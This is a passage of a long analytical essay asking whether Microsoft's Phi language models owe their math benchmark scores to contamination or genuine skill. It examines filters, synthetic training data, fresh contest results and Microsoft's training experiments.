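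Most of the models solved about 95% of the original problems, and nearly all lost around 10% when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy less, especially for larger models. *GSM-Symbolic* found instead that irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy a lot and new numbers only a little. Much of the difference may come from the prompts, because Xu and colleagues warned the models that the question might be a trick and told them to look for irrelevant information. The sentences Xu and colleagues added may also have been easier to dismiss. In one problem, Lee earns money by mowing lawns, and they added that Lee's neighbor also mowed 16 lawns.

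The models did worst when the final sentence revised an earlier one, for example by saying that a person reads 50 pages a day instead of 30. They solved fewer three-step problems of this kind than original seven-step problems, so the revision itself adds difficulty beyond any longer calculation.

Xu and colleagues conclude that all the models rely to some degree on recall, but recall may not explain all of the accuracy lost when the numbers were changed. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 3.3% of the problems with new numbers were invalid, which could account for about a third of the loss. The new numbers may also have made the arithmetic harder. The paper charts each model's accuracy without listing exact scores, and its discussion of these results does not describe Phi-4 or any other Phi model as unusually fragile.

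Errors in GSM8K itself also affect models' scores. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) corrected wrong answers and ambiguous questions in fifteen benchmarks, and this work led to a cleaned-up test set called GSM8K-Platinum. It found that even the leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems, which the errors had helped to hide. The corrected answers can also be used to test whether Phi memorized GSM8K, because a model that memorized the old wrong answers should lose points on those items, while one that works out the solutions should score higher.

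Dekoninck and colleagues tested the models with *ConStat*, which judges each model by comparing it with others. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two sets of problems for the test, one of reworded GSM8K problems and one of about 1,000 new problems. Neither Phi-2 nor Phi-3-mini did significantly worse than expected on either set. Mistral 7B did, and its GSM8K score was 8.3 points higher than its result on the new problems predicted.

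This is evidence in Phi's favor, with two reservations. Phi was trained on text by OpenAI models, so problems by GPT-4 Turbo may be unusually similar to its training data. The method can also miss a moderate effect. When the researchers deliberately trained models on GSM8K test problems, the only case they failed to detect on new problems was a version of Phi-2 whose score was inflated by about 5 points, which is about the size of Phi-2's gap on GSM1k.

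Both Phi models stood out when their GSM8K scores were compared with those predicted from MathQA, the other collection of word problems. Phi-2 scored 39.5 points higher than predicted and Phi-3-mini scored 19.3 points higher. But the models had to answer MathQA's multiple-choice questions without writing out any steps, which the researchers suspect puts small models trained for reasoning at a disadvantage. Letting Phi write out its work on MathQA would test this.

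### Does Phi lose more than comparable models?

The table compares accuracy losses, in percentage points, across the two runs of the changed-number test for models that appear in both.

| Model | Loss in the 2024 test | Loss in the 2026 repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 11.6 | 20.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 5.9 | 0.2 |
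| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Mathstral 7B | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | −0.6 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 7.9 | 3.4 |

Phi-2 lost more points than any other model here in both runs, including Gemma 2 2B, which is similar in size, and Mistral 7B Instruct, which is similar in accuracy. The three later Phi models lost an average of 5.6 points in the first run and 3.9 in the second, compared with 4.8 and 6.0 for the four other models with at least 7 billion parameters. On this evidence, the Phi-3 generation is no more sensitive to changed numbers than other small models, even though two of its three models here have only 3.8 billion parameters.

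## Phi-4 and the developers' answer: stricter filtering and new contests

Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, seven months after the first GSM1k results. It is the same size as Phi-3-medium but relies more heavily on synthetic data. In the technical report, Abdin and colleagues respond to the concern about overfitting with an improved filter for removing test problems from the training data and with Phi-4's scores on math contests held after they had collected that data.

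### How Microsoft made Phi-4's training data

Microsoft trained Phi-3 first mainly on selected web text and then mainly on synthetic text. It trained Phi-4 on a largely synthetic mixture from the start. The table shows the sources of the roughly 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats, in Phi-4's main training run.

| Source | Share of training | Different tokens | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
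| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web text rewritten by a model | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Selected web text | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, some of it synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar sources | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Language models therefore wrote at least 55% of this mixture. Phi-4 trained on the synthetic text almost 14 times, so it would have trained on any reworded test problem in that text about as often.

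The developers made 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, each with its own source material and series of prompts. They started with passages from web pages, books and code, which they called seeds. They picked out pages with educational value, cut them into passages, and scored each passage for its facts and reasoning. A language model then rewrote the passages as exercises, discussions or reasoning tasks. Seeds should help with the lack of variety that Eldan had described, because the model has to write about whatever the passage contains.

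A model then criticized and revised its own drafts. One example in the report is a reading exercise based on a scientific text about stress and DNA. The critique was that students could answer it from the text alone, so the next draft brought in the stress hormone cortisol. The critique of that draft was that it was still too easy for advanced undergraduates and needed another revision.

The developers also collected questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. They discarded a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if the answers were all different. For the remaining questions, they treated the most common answer as correct. For example, if five attempts at a question give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, the question stays in the set with 12 as its answer.

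This step may have removed many grade-school problems, since a strong model gives the same answer to almost any GSM8K problem every time. Abdin and colleagues don't say which model answered the questions, so it is hard to know how many easy questions remained.

The developers also gathered tens of millions of organic problems and solutions from public websites, existing datasets and outside suppliers. Many of the solutions were inaccurate, so the developers replaced them with synthetic ones, again using majority votes to improve accuracy. They found that such question-and-answer data contributed significantly to mathematical reasoning. Phi-4 is therefore known to have trained on a huge collection of the kinds of questions that benchmarks contain. It is unclear how much of its ability carries over to other kinds of questions.

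### The case for synthetic text

Besides the "spoonfeeding" argument about the order of a solution, the developers argue that the format of training data matters. If a fact appears only in web forums, a model may associate it with forum posts and fail to produce it in a chat. Rewriting the fact in the style of a chat makes it easier for the model to use there.

Critics could use the format argument too. If knowledge is easier to use when the training text looks like the expected output, then training on exercises that look like a benchmark should raise the benchmark score more than general skill. The argument about order explains why a model learns well from step-by-step solutions, but the model would learn just as easily from a step-by-step solution to a near-copy of a test problem.

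One part of Phi-4's later training fits the developers' case better. The developers looked for single tokens that strongly affect whether a solution succeeds. In their example, GPT-4o solves a competition problem in 31% of attempts, but it succeeds much more often when it writes "negative" at one point instead of the more usual "product". They collected such cases, including about 77,000 from math, and trained Phi-4 to prefer the tokens that made success more likely. Its accuracy on MATH, the benchmark of competition problems, rose from 77.1% to 80.5% over this stage. This training rewards good choices in the middle of a solution, so memorized answers are a less likely explanation for the improvement.

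### Searching for overlapping text

The filter compares every training text with the items of 20 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. It first looks for 13-grams, or runs of 13 words, that also occur in a test item. A single match marks the text as contaminated, unless the run is on a list of common phrases, which are mostly multiple-choice boilerplate such as "a i only b ii only c iii only".

If the filter finds no such match, it counts the 7-grams that the training text shares with each test item and calculates

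overlap = shared 7-grams ÷ number of 7-grams in the shorter text

The overlap is divided by the shorter text's total so that a short test problem can still be detected inside a long document. If the highest overlap with any test item reaches a threshold, the filter marks the text as contaminated. If it exceeds only a second, lower threshold, the filter records a partial match. Abdin and colleagues do not publish either threshold or the number of texts the filter removed.

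Their example comes from Orca-Math, a Microsoft set of about 200,000 synthetic word problems. One problem closely resembles a test item in AGIEval, a benchmark of exam questions. In the test item, the average weight of ten oarsmen in a boat rises by 1.8 kg when a new man replaces one who weighs 53 kg, and the task is to find the new man's weight. The total rises by 10 × 1.8 = 18 kg, so he weighs 53 + 18 = 71 kg.

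The Orca-Math problem has the same 53 kg and 1.8 kg, but the new man's weight is given as 71 kg, which is the answer to the other problem, and the unknown is the number of oarsmen. The answer is (71 − 53) ÷ 1.8 = 10, the number of oarsmen given in the other problem.

The filter catches this pair at the first step, because both problems contain the words "one of the crew who weighs 53 kg is replaced by a new". They also share fifteen 7-grams, for an overlap of 0.39.

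This example supports the developers by showing that the filter can catch more than exact copies, since the two problems ask for different quantities. It also confirms the critics' point that a near-copy of a test item can turn up in a synthetic dataset, including one from Microsoft. The developers had improved the filter since the earlier Phi models, but they don't describe the old version, so it is unclear whether similar problems got into the data for Phi-2 or Phi-3.

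The example also shows how easily a near-copy could pass the filter. If the Orca-Math problem had used 58 kg and 2.5 kg instead of 53 kg and 1.8 kg, with everything else unchanged, the longest shared run would shrink to eight words and only three 7-grams would match, for an overlap of about 0.08. The problem would then pass unless the threshold were very low. Word problems contain a number every few words, so changing the numbers breaks up most of the long runs the filter relies on. Rewording has the same effect, as with the problem about Janet's ducks.

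Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that n-gram methods fail in some cases, including rephrasing, and that this "leaves some uncertainty about the true extent of generalization". Spiesberger and colleagues later found that the filters they tested missed nearly all reworded coding problems, so the uncertainty is considerable.

Phi-4, trained with the stricter filter, scored 2.2 points higher on GSM8K at the end of its main training run than Phi-3-medium had at the same stage. If Phi-3-medium's score had depended heavily on copied test items, one might expect a lower score once a better filter removed them. But Phi-4 also trained on more and different synthetic data, which could have made up for such a loss.

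Outsiders cannot check how well the filter worked because Microsoft has not released the training data. In a public data summary for Phi-4, Microsoft (2025) lists only broad categories, such as "textbook-like" synthetic data for teaching math and coding. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave the summary overall grades of D and F in its evaluation, *phi 4*.

### The contests of November 2024

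A test on new problems avoids the filter's weaknesses. The developers chose the AMC 10 and AMC 12, multiple-choice contests that lead to the Math Olympiad and that more than 150,000 American students take each year. Each contest has two versions of 25 questions, and the four papers contain 78 different questions because some appear in both the AMC 10 and the AMC 12. The questions became public on or after November 6, 2024. Microsoft says it had finished collecting data for Phi-4 by June 30, so these questions cannot have leaked into the training data.

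A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, so the maximum is 150. The technical report shows the results only as a chart, but a review by Graphcore Research, part of a British chip company, gives Phi-4's average as 91.8. If Phi-4 left nothing blank, it averaged about 15 correct answers out of 25. Guessing at random would earn about 30 points.

Phi-4 scored highest among the compared models that do not write out long chains of reasoning, ahead of its teacher, GPT-4o. Models that do write long chains scored much higher. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 124.5 points, though it used four times as many tokens as Phi-4 and has more than twice as many parameters.

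Abdin and colleagues conclude that overfitting and contamination do not explain Phi-4's high score on MATH. But the developers did not run the models on a matching set of older AMC questions, so the contest results can't show whether accuracy drops on new questions. If Phi-4 had scored 110 on the 2023 contests, for example, its 91.8 on the new ones would be much less reassuring. Testing earlier years would have taken little work, though the difficulty of the contests can change from year to year.

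The comparison with other models partly fills this gap. Phi-4 scored 80.4% on MATH, compared with 80.0% for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 74.6% for GPT-4o. If Phi-4's score had been much more inflated than theirs, Phi-4 should have fallen behind them on the new contests, but it stayed ahead. This is good evidence that Phi-4 is no more overfit to MATH than these models are, though it does not rule out overfitting in any of them.

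The scores are more uncertain than the chart's error bars show. The bars cover only how much a model's score varies when it answers the same questions repeatedly. They don't account for the choice of questions, and a different set of 78 could have suited Phi-4 better or worse. If the model tends to either always solve or always fail a given question, this choice alone gives its average score a standard error of about 9 points. The error is smaller when comparing two models, because both answered the same questions.

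Even the number of runs is unclear. The chart's caption gives it as 100, but the appendix describes 10 answers to each question. With 10 runs, the error bars should be about three times as wide as with 100, though the averages would change little.

According to a footnote, the developers tested all three candidates for the final model on the contests. They chose one for other reasons and before measuring its score, but after seeing the scores of the other two, so the contests were not entirely separate from the choice of model. The effect must be small, though, because all three scored above 89, and choosing the best instead of the worst would have added less than 3 points.

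A bigger limitation is that the AMC, unlike GSM8K, is not a grade-school test. Its questions require algebra, geometry and counting arguments, and a model could do well on them without being equally good at new grade-school word problems. Phi-4 also learned from tens of millions of problems, which may well have included many old contest questions. Using new contests rules out leaked answers, but practice on similar earlier questions would still help Phi-4, just as it helps students.

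Graphcore Research raises a related doubt about the claim that Phi-4 surpasses its teacher, GPT-4o. The tests on which Phi-4 beats GPT-4o are narrow, and its training emphasized questions and answers, which may have given it an unfair advantage. The AMC is also a question-and-answer test, so Phi-4's success there does not remove this doubt.

### Why PhiBench is not an independent test

Microsoft's developers also tested Phi-4 on PhiBench, a private benchmark whose questions they wrote themselves and kept out of the training data. It covers more skills than most public tests. Its math tasks include finding the error in a proof and inventing a related problem, and its coding tasks include finding bugs and explaining code.

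PhiBench therefore protects against contamination, but not against overfitting. The developers used it to choose data mixtures and training settings, find Phi-4's weaknesses, and decide what data to add. If they tried many mixtures and kept the one with the best PhiBench score, part of that score is luck. If they added exercises to fix the errors they saw, Phi-4 became better at PhiBench in particular. PhiBench can still help guide training, but the final evaluation should use a different test.

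Still, guiding development with private questions is better than guiding it with public ones, because developers then tune the model less to the public benchmarks. Phi-4's developers did not stop using public questions entirely, since their comparisons of data mixtures also include scores on GSM8K and MATH.

Phi-4 compared less favorably with other models on PhiBench than on public tests. It scored 56.2%, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.6% and GPT-4o, its teacher, scored 72.4%. Phi-4 trailed GPT-4o by 16 points on a benchmark that had guided its training, after beating it by 6 on MATH. This could mean that Phi-4's strength depends on familiar kinds of questions. But PhiBench tests many skills besides math, and one would expect a small model that specializes in science and math questions to do worse on a broad test.

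### Phi-4-reasoning

On April 30, 2025, Microsoft released two versions of Phi-4 that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. According to *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the developers made the first, Phi-4-reasoning, by training Phi-4 on 1.4 million questions with solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. They chose questions at the edge of Phi-4's ability, where it had the most to learn. For the second, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, they added a short round of reinforcement learning on only about 6,000 math problems, in which a program rewarded correct answers.

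Many of the questions came from public websites and existing datasets, and the developers had a model rewrite some of them so that a program could check the answer. In one example, the original task was to prove that a triangle ABC is isosceles, given that certain triangles inside it have equal perimeters. The synthetic version adds that AB = 13 and BC = 10, and the task is to find the length of AC. But the original conditions force AB and BC to be equal, so no such triangle exists. One example doesn't show how common such errors are, though the developers presumably thought this one was good when they chose it.

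Problems with short final answers also match the format of many contests. When the developers added synthetic problems of this type, accuracy rose by 3% to 10% on the 2022 to 2024 exams of the AIME, a contest for students who do well on the AMC. The AIME has 30 problems a year, all with whole-number answers.

### Old and new contest problems

The developers used AIME 2024 to track progress during training and chose the version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus that scored highest on it. For an independent test, they therefore used two newer contests from February 2025, AIME 2025 and a harder tournament called HMMT.

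Scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 allow a comparison between an older public test and a newer one of the same kind, which the AMC test did not. The table gives the results that Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues report, including some they took from other developers. Differences are in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74.6% | 63.1% | 11.5 |
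| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 81.3% | 78.0% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 70.4% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 69.3% | 51.5% | 17.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 65.8% | 13.7 |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 54.8% | 8.8 |
| o1 | 74.6% | 71.4% | 3.2 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 88.0% | 82.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.3% | 53.0% | 2.3 |

Every model scored lower on the newer contest. The average drop was 7.4 points for the two Phi models and 8.5 for the other seven, so Phi's drop again looks typical. Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost only 3.3 points, even though the developers had selected it for its AIME 2024 score, which should have inflated that score a little.

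Each contest has only 30 problems, so the differences are very uncertain. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues show that results vary widely even between runs on the same problems. Over 50 runs on AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B scored from 30% to 70%, and two averages of five runs each can differ by 5 to 10 points. The developers therefore averaged 50 runs of their own models on AIME 2025 and 64 on HMMT. This gives much steadier results but can't make up for the small number of problems.

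*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) independently tested models on the newer contests. The project tests models on math competitions soon after the problems appear, and each model answers every problem four times. The table shows the results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and some other models.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 74.2% | 46.7% |
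| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 14 billion | 49.2% | 31.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 65.8% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 70 billion | 55.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | undisclosed | 86.7% | 67.5% |

Microsoft had reported 78.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.6% on HMMT for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Chance variation between runs could easily explain the AIME difference. The 7-point HMMT difference is a little larger than expected from chance, and different settings may have contributed.

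The independent scores still support the developers' main claim. Phi-4-reasoning-plus roughly matched DeepSeek-R1, a model almost 50 times its size, and led the DeepSeek model of its own size by 25 points on AIME and 15 on HMMT. Both 14-billion-parameter models were trained on a larger model's chains of reasoning. Phi's lead could come from its textbook-style training, a better teacher model, or the added reinforcement learning.

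Balunovic and colleagues also looked for contamination in AIME 2024, using students' results to adjust for changes in difficulty. Suppose students at a certain rank solved 60% of the problems in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that solves 50% of the 2025 problems should then solve about 60% of the 2024 problems. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known. The researchers do not single out Phi.

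### How new were the new problems?

Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues write that AIME 2025 appeared after they had finalized the training data, so it "remains contamination free". But Microsoft's *Phi 4 reasoning* (2025), the model's description on Hugging Face, gives the cutoff for public data as "March 2025 and earlier", which is after the contest. Both statements may be true if the math problems were final before the rest of the data, or if March is only a cautious upper limit. If some math data did arrive later, the filter may not have removed problems from AIME 2025 or HMMT, because neither contest is on its list of benchmarks.

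A new contest can still contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of Phi-4-reasoning's developers, had pointed out two of them.

The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the first divides the second exactly when b + 7 divides 56. The possible bases are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. Someone had already asked on Quora when b + 7 divides 9b + 7.

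Most of the eight problems were among the easier ones, and the researchers concluded that they did not affect the overall results. They found only one such problem in HMMT, so it is probably a better test than AIME. Every model in the table scored lower on HMMT than on AIME, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus's drop was almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's.

### Tasks outside math

Microsoft Research's *Phi-Reasoning* (2025) argues that reasoning is "a transferable meta-skill". As evidence, it reports results on tasks that the training had not targeted, such as finding a meeting time that suits several people or the shortest route through a set of cities. On such planning and search problems, the new models scored 30 to 60 points higher than Phi-4.

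These gains are hard to explain by practice on contest problems, and they are some of the best evidence for transfer in the Phi family. But they came from training a model to write long chains of reasoning after it had already had textbook-style training, so they don't show how much the textbook-style data contributed. The new training also included logic puzzles, which made the test tasks more familiar than the developers' description suggests. And because the new models write much longer answers than Phi-4, some of the gain may come from having more room to check and correct their work.

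### Later Phi models

Microsoft later returned to familiar tests. For the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-reasoning, it highlighted results on Math-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both tests were public before the model came out. In March 2026, Microsoft added Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which also accepts images. VentureBeat reported the company's claim that the model matches or exceeds systems many times its size.

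Phi-4-reasoning-plus has no MathArena scores for BRUMO or CMIMC, two other student contests from 2025. Since anyone can download the model, researchers could still test it on contests held after its release, which would avoid the uncertainty about its data cutoff.

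## Training experiments: do synthetic exercises teach skills or a test format?

To isolate the effect of synthetic exercises, researchers have to change the exercises and train again, because finished models differ in much besides their training data. Microsoft has published several such experiments. The ones closest to GSM8K use word problems that language models wrote to imitate existing ones.

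### TinyGSM

TinyGSM is a set of 12.3 million grade-school math problems with solutions in Python. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, including Phi's developers Bubeck and Eldan, presented it in December 2023. GPT-3.5 wrote all the problems and solutions, and *TinyGSM* puts the cost at about $3,600.

The synthetic problems were generated from the 7,473 official GSM8K training questions. GPT-3.5 was usually given one of these questions without its solution and prompted to write new problems with varied language and several logical steps in each. About a third of the set came from GSM8K questions to which earlier researchers had added irrelevant information. On average, the set has more than 1,600 synthetic problems per training question.

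The researchers threw out problems that were very short, contained no numbers or came with a program that did not run. They did not check whether the answers were right. They considered keeping only problems on which repeated GPT-3.5 solutions agreed, but GPT-3.5 was consistent only on easy problems, so the remaining set would have been too easy to be useful.

They then trained models of three sizes on TinyGSM. Some started with random parameters, and others had first trained on the same data as phi-1.5. The table shows their accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

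| Parameters | TinyGSM only | Phi-1.5's data, then TinyGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 53.1% | 63.3% |
| 350 million | 55.5% | 65.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 57.3% | 68.2% |

A model with 125 million parameters, trained only on these exercises, solved more than half of the GSM8K problems. Llama 2 70B, which is over 500 times larger, solved 56.8%, though unlike the small model it had to do the arithmetic itself. Benchmark-style training alone can therefore produce a high GSM8K score in a model with no general training. The small model solved test problems that were new to it, so it had not simply memorized answers, but it had probably learned to do little beyond solving problems of this kind.

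Training first on phi-1.5's data added 10 to 11 points at every size. This fits the developers' view that broad textbook-style data teaches skills that a narrow set of exercises does not. But any large body of text and code might have helped as much, and the researchers did not test a model first trained on ordinary web text.

Phi-2 scored 74.3% after training on TinyGSM, up from the 61.1% Microsoft had reported. The size of the gain suggests that Phi-2 had not already trained on TinyGSM, but the scores are not strictly comparable because the model answered in words before this training and in code after it.

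The headline score of 81.5% required a second model, a verifier. The 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote 48 solutions to each problem, and the verifier, which had been trained on attempts at GSM8K's official training questions, picked the one most likely to be correct. Together they beat GPT-3.5, which scored 77.4%. The researchers noticed that the verifier's ratings of individual steps were sometimes strange even when its final rating was right. They suspect that it relies on patterns in the first model's solutions that may not occur elsewhere.

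GPT-3.5 might have been trained on the GSM8K test set and reproduced parts of it. To check, the researchers removed punctuation and numbers from the 11.0 million distinct questions and searched for runs of 13 words that also occur in a test problem. Only 22 questions had a match, and about 38,000 (0.35%) shared a run of eight words with a test problem. Because it ignores numbers, this search is better than Phi-4's later filter at finding copies in which only the numbers differ.

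In one of the 22 matches, the test problem gives the discounted price Kyle paid for a bestselling book and asks for the original price, and the synthetic problem asks the same about a book in a bookstore. Another match is harmless because the problems share only an ending in which people split money equally. *TinyGSM* acknowledges that this search misses paraphrases. The researchers also considered comparing embeddings, but these mostly grouped problems by topic rather than by the calculation required.

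To test robustness, the researchers used SVAMP, a set of 1,000 problems that vary simple arithmetic questions in ways that often confuse language models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model and verifier together scored 75.6%, about 6 points lower than on GSM8K. The average drop across all nine combinations of model and verifier sizes was 2.6 points. The two sets are hard to compare because SVAMP's original questions are generally easier than GSM8K's, but its variations are confusing. Still, most of the skill carried over to problems from a different source.

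Researchers still use TinyGSM in this way. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) and *SwaFlow* (2026) both train small models of newer designs on it and score them on GSM8K. This is a reasonable way to compare designs because every model is trained on the same data, but the scores are not comparable with those of general-purpose models.

### Orca-Math

A second Microsoft project, *Orca-Math* (Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues, 2024), used a wider range of seed problems. The researchers collected 36,217 problems from the training and validation splits of 11 public datasets, including GSM8K, MathQA and SVAMP, then used language models to expand the collection in two ways.

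One procedure inverts a problem by giving its answer and asking for one of the original numbers, taking each number in turn. For example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72 clips. The inverted problem gives the total and asks how many she sold in April. This procedure produced 120,445 problems. The problem about oarsmen that Phi-4's developers later caught with their filter has the same inverted form.

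The other procedure makes problems harder. One model suggests complications and another writes them into the problem. A question about coins that Joanne collects from a fountain over four hours became one about two fountains, and then one about four fountains and eight hours. The procedure added 37,157 problems, and another 6,216 came from a public set called DMath. The total reaches the advertised 200,000 only if it includes the seed problems, so GSM8K's training problems are probably in the set.

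Mitra and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on new problems with solutions written by GPT-4-Turbo. Without this training, Mistral 7B had scored 38.1% on GSM8K in the first GSM1k results. Its score rose to 79.9% after one pass through the new problems and 81.5% after a second, then fell to 80.4% after a third.

To improve on this, the researchers had the model attempt every problem four times after one training pass. GPT-4 compared the answers with the teacher's, and the researchers then trained the model to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones. After two rounds, the model scored 86.8%. When only the teacher's solutions counted as good examples, the score after the first round was 2.3 points lower, so the model also benefited from its own correct solutions.

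The finished model scored between 91.1% and 99.4% on six other sets of word problems, including 91.3% on SVAMP. The training portions of all six sets had supplied seeds, so the model had practiced on problems from the same sources. The scores therefore do not show how it would do on a kind of problem it had not practiced.

Mitra and colleagues did not use test problems as seeds, and they checked for accidental overlap by comparing the words in each test question with those in the most similar training questions:

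overlap = distinct words in both questions ÷ distinct words in either question

The overlap measure excluded common words such as "the". Eight of the 1,319 test questions had an overlap above 0.5, and seven of those eight still did when the search covered only the seeds, so most of the close resemblances existed before any language model wrote new problems.

This check can detect inverted test problems as well as exact copies, since the two versions of the clip problem have an overlap of about 0.8. It would miss a problem with the same calculation but a new story.

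Neither project tested its models on fresh problems, since GSM1k did not exist yet. Such a test would have been especially useful for Orca-Math, because another math-trained version of Mistral 7B had the largest accuracy gap in the first GSM1k results. The two projects partly support both sides. Synthetic exercises taught small models to solve problems they had not seen, but the exercises and the tests covered the same narrow type of problem.

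### Phi-1.5 with and without synthetic text

TinyGSM and Orca-Math are sets of exercises for one subject, whereas Phi's textbooks cover thousands of topics. The best early evidence on the effect of this broader approach is a comparison in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. Microsoft trained three models of the same size and design: one only on selected web text and code, phi-1.5 on synthetic text and code, and phi-1.5-web on all of these.

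| Test | Web text and code | Synthetic text and code | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | under 3% | 40.2% | 44.6% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 17.2% | 34.1% | 41.4% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.9% | 44.4% | 44.9% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 30.9% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% |

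Training on synthetic text greatly improved accuracy on grade-school math. The web-trained model did no better than guessing, while phi-1.5 solved two problems in five. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the two models trained on synthetic text answered in Python, while the web-trained model probably had to do the arithmetic itself.

The gains in common sense and school science support the developers' view that the exercises teach skills. Exercises aimed only at GSM8K would probably not raise a model's WinoGrande score by 13 points. But the common-sense and science benchmarks are also public, and the textbooks may have included practice for them. HellaSwag scores barely changed, so the synthetic text did not help with everything.

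The size of the GSM8K gain does not necessarily reflect the benefit of a broad education. In TinyGSM, exercises alone took much smaller models from nothing to 53%. If phi-1.5's 20 billion tokens of synthetic text included enough grade-school word problems, those problems could have produced most of the gain.

Phi-1.5-web, which trained on web text as well as synthetic text, scored another 4.4 points higher on GSM8K. It also trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 150 billion, so the improvement may have come from longer training rather than from the web text.

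### The data comparisons for Phi-4

While developing Phi-4, Abdin and colleagues ran several experiments on the balance between synthetic and organic data. In one, they compared 4 passes through a set of synthetic text with 12, keeping the total amount of training constant, so the models with 4 passes saw more new web text. The models with 12 passes scored higher on MMLU, so repeating good synthetic text helped more than adding web text.

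This result led the developers to train a 13-billion-parameter model without any ordinary web text, and a version in which half the data was web text rewritten by a model. They compared both with Phi-3-medium, which had learned from web and synthetic text. In a separate experiment, they trained 7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures and compared them with one trained on the final Phi-4 mixture. The table shows the differences in percentage points. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

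| Training data | Compared with | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | Phi-3-medium | +2.2 | +4.9 | +12.1 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic, half rewritten web | Phi-3-medium | +1.8 | +8.1 | +13.3 | −7.7 |
| Equal shares of synthetic, web and rewritten web | Phi-4's mixture | −5.8 | −5.4 | −1.2 | +3.3 |
| Mostly synthetic | Phi-4's mixture | +2.1 | +4.0 | −6.1 | −3.0 |

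The synthetic-only model did better than Phi-3-medium at math and coding, but it was much worse at recalling facts and made up more information. Its synthetic data included sources that Phi-3 had not used, so better exercises could explain the gains as easily as a larger share of synthetic text.

The mixture experiment is easier to interpret because the developers changed only the shares of synthetic, web and rewritten text, which together made up three quarters of the training data. Moving from equal shares to mostly synthetic text raised accuracy by 7.9 points on GSM8K and 9.4 points on MATH, but lowered it by 6.3 points on TriviaQA. The developers chose a compromise to preserve factual knowledge. They found that the advantage of the more synthetic mixtures mostly disappeared after the final stages of training, so the exact mixture may have affected the finished Phi-4 less than it affected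 these scores.

Abdin and colleagues found that questions written by people were "substantially more effective" than synthetic ones. Having a model rewrite those questions to produce more of them also helped, but less. They do not publish the figures. Human-written questions may be better training material, or they may resemble the tests more closely. Abdin and colleagues note that benchmarks such as MMLU often consist of questions collected from the web, where they also found many of their own.

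Phi's developers also used a model to find chains of reasoning in books, papers and code and turn them into questions and answers. They write that, if done well, training on the result can improve scores on academic and internal benchmarks far more than training on the original text. The subject matter is the same in both cases. The questions may force the model to practice the reasoning, which would be a real improvement in teaching, or they may just accustom it to the question-and-answer format that most benchmarks use.

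Every gain in these experiments could mean either that synthetic exercises teach mathematical reasoning or that they teach a model to handle benchmark-style math questions. In both cases, the exercises should raise scores on GSM8K and MATH and do little for trivia. Testing on a replica of the benchmark could not distinguish between the two explanations either, because a replica copies the benchmark's format.

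A more informative experiment would train two copies of a model on equal amounts of synthetic math, one on short word problems like those in GSM8K and the other on the same arithmetic in another form, such as tables, recipes or household accounts. The exercises would have taught a skill if both copies did equally well on both forms, and a format if each did well only on the form it was trained on. Microsoft's published comparisons instead vary the amount of synthetic text or its sources.

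### Giving every model the same practice

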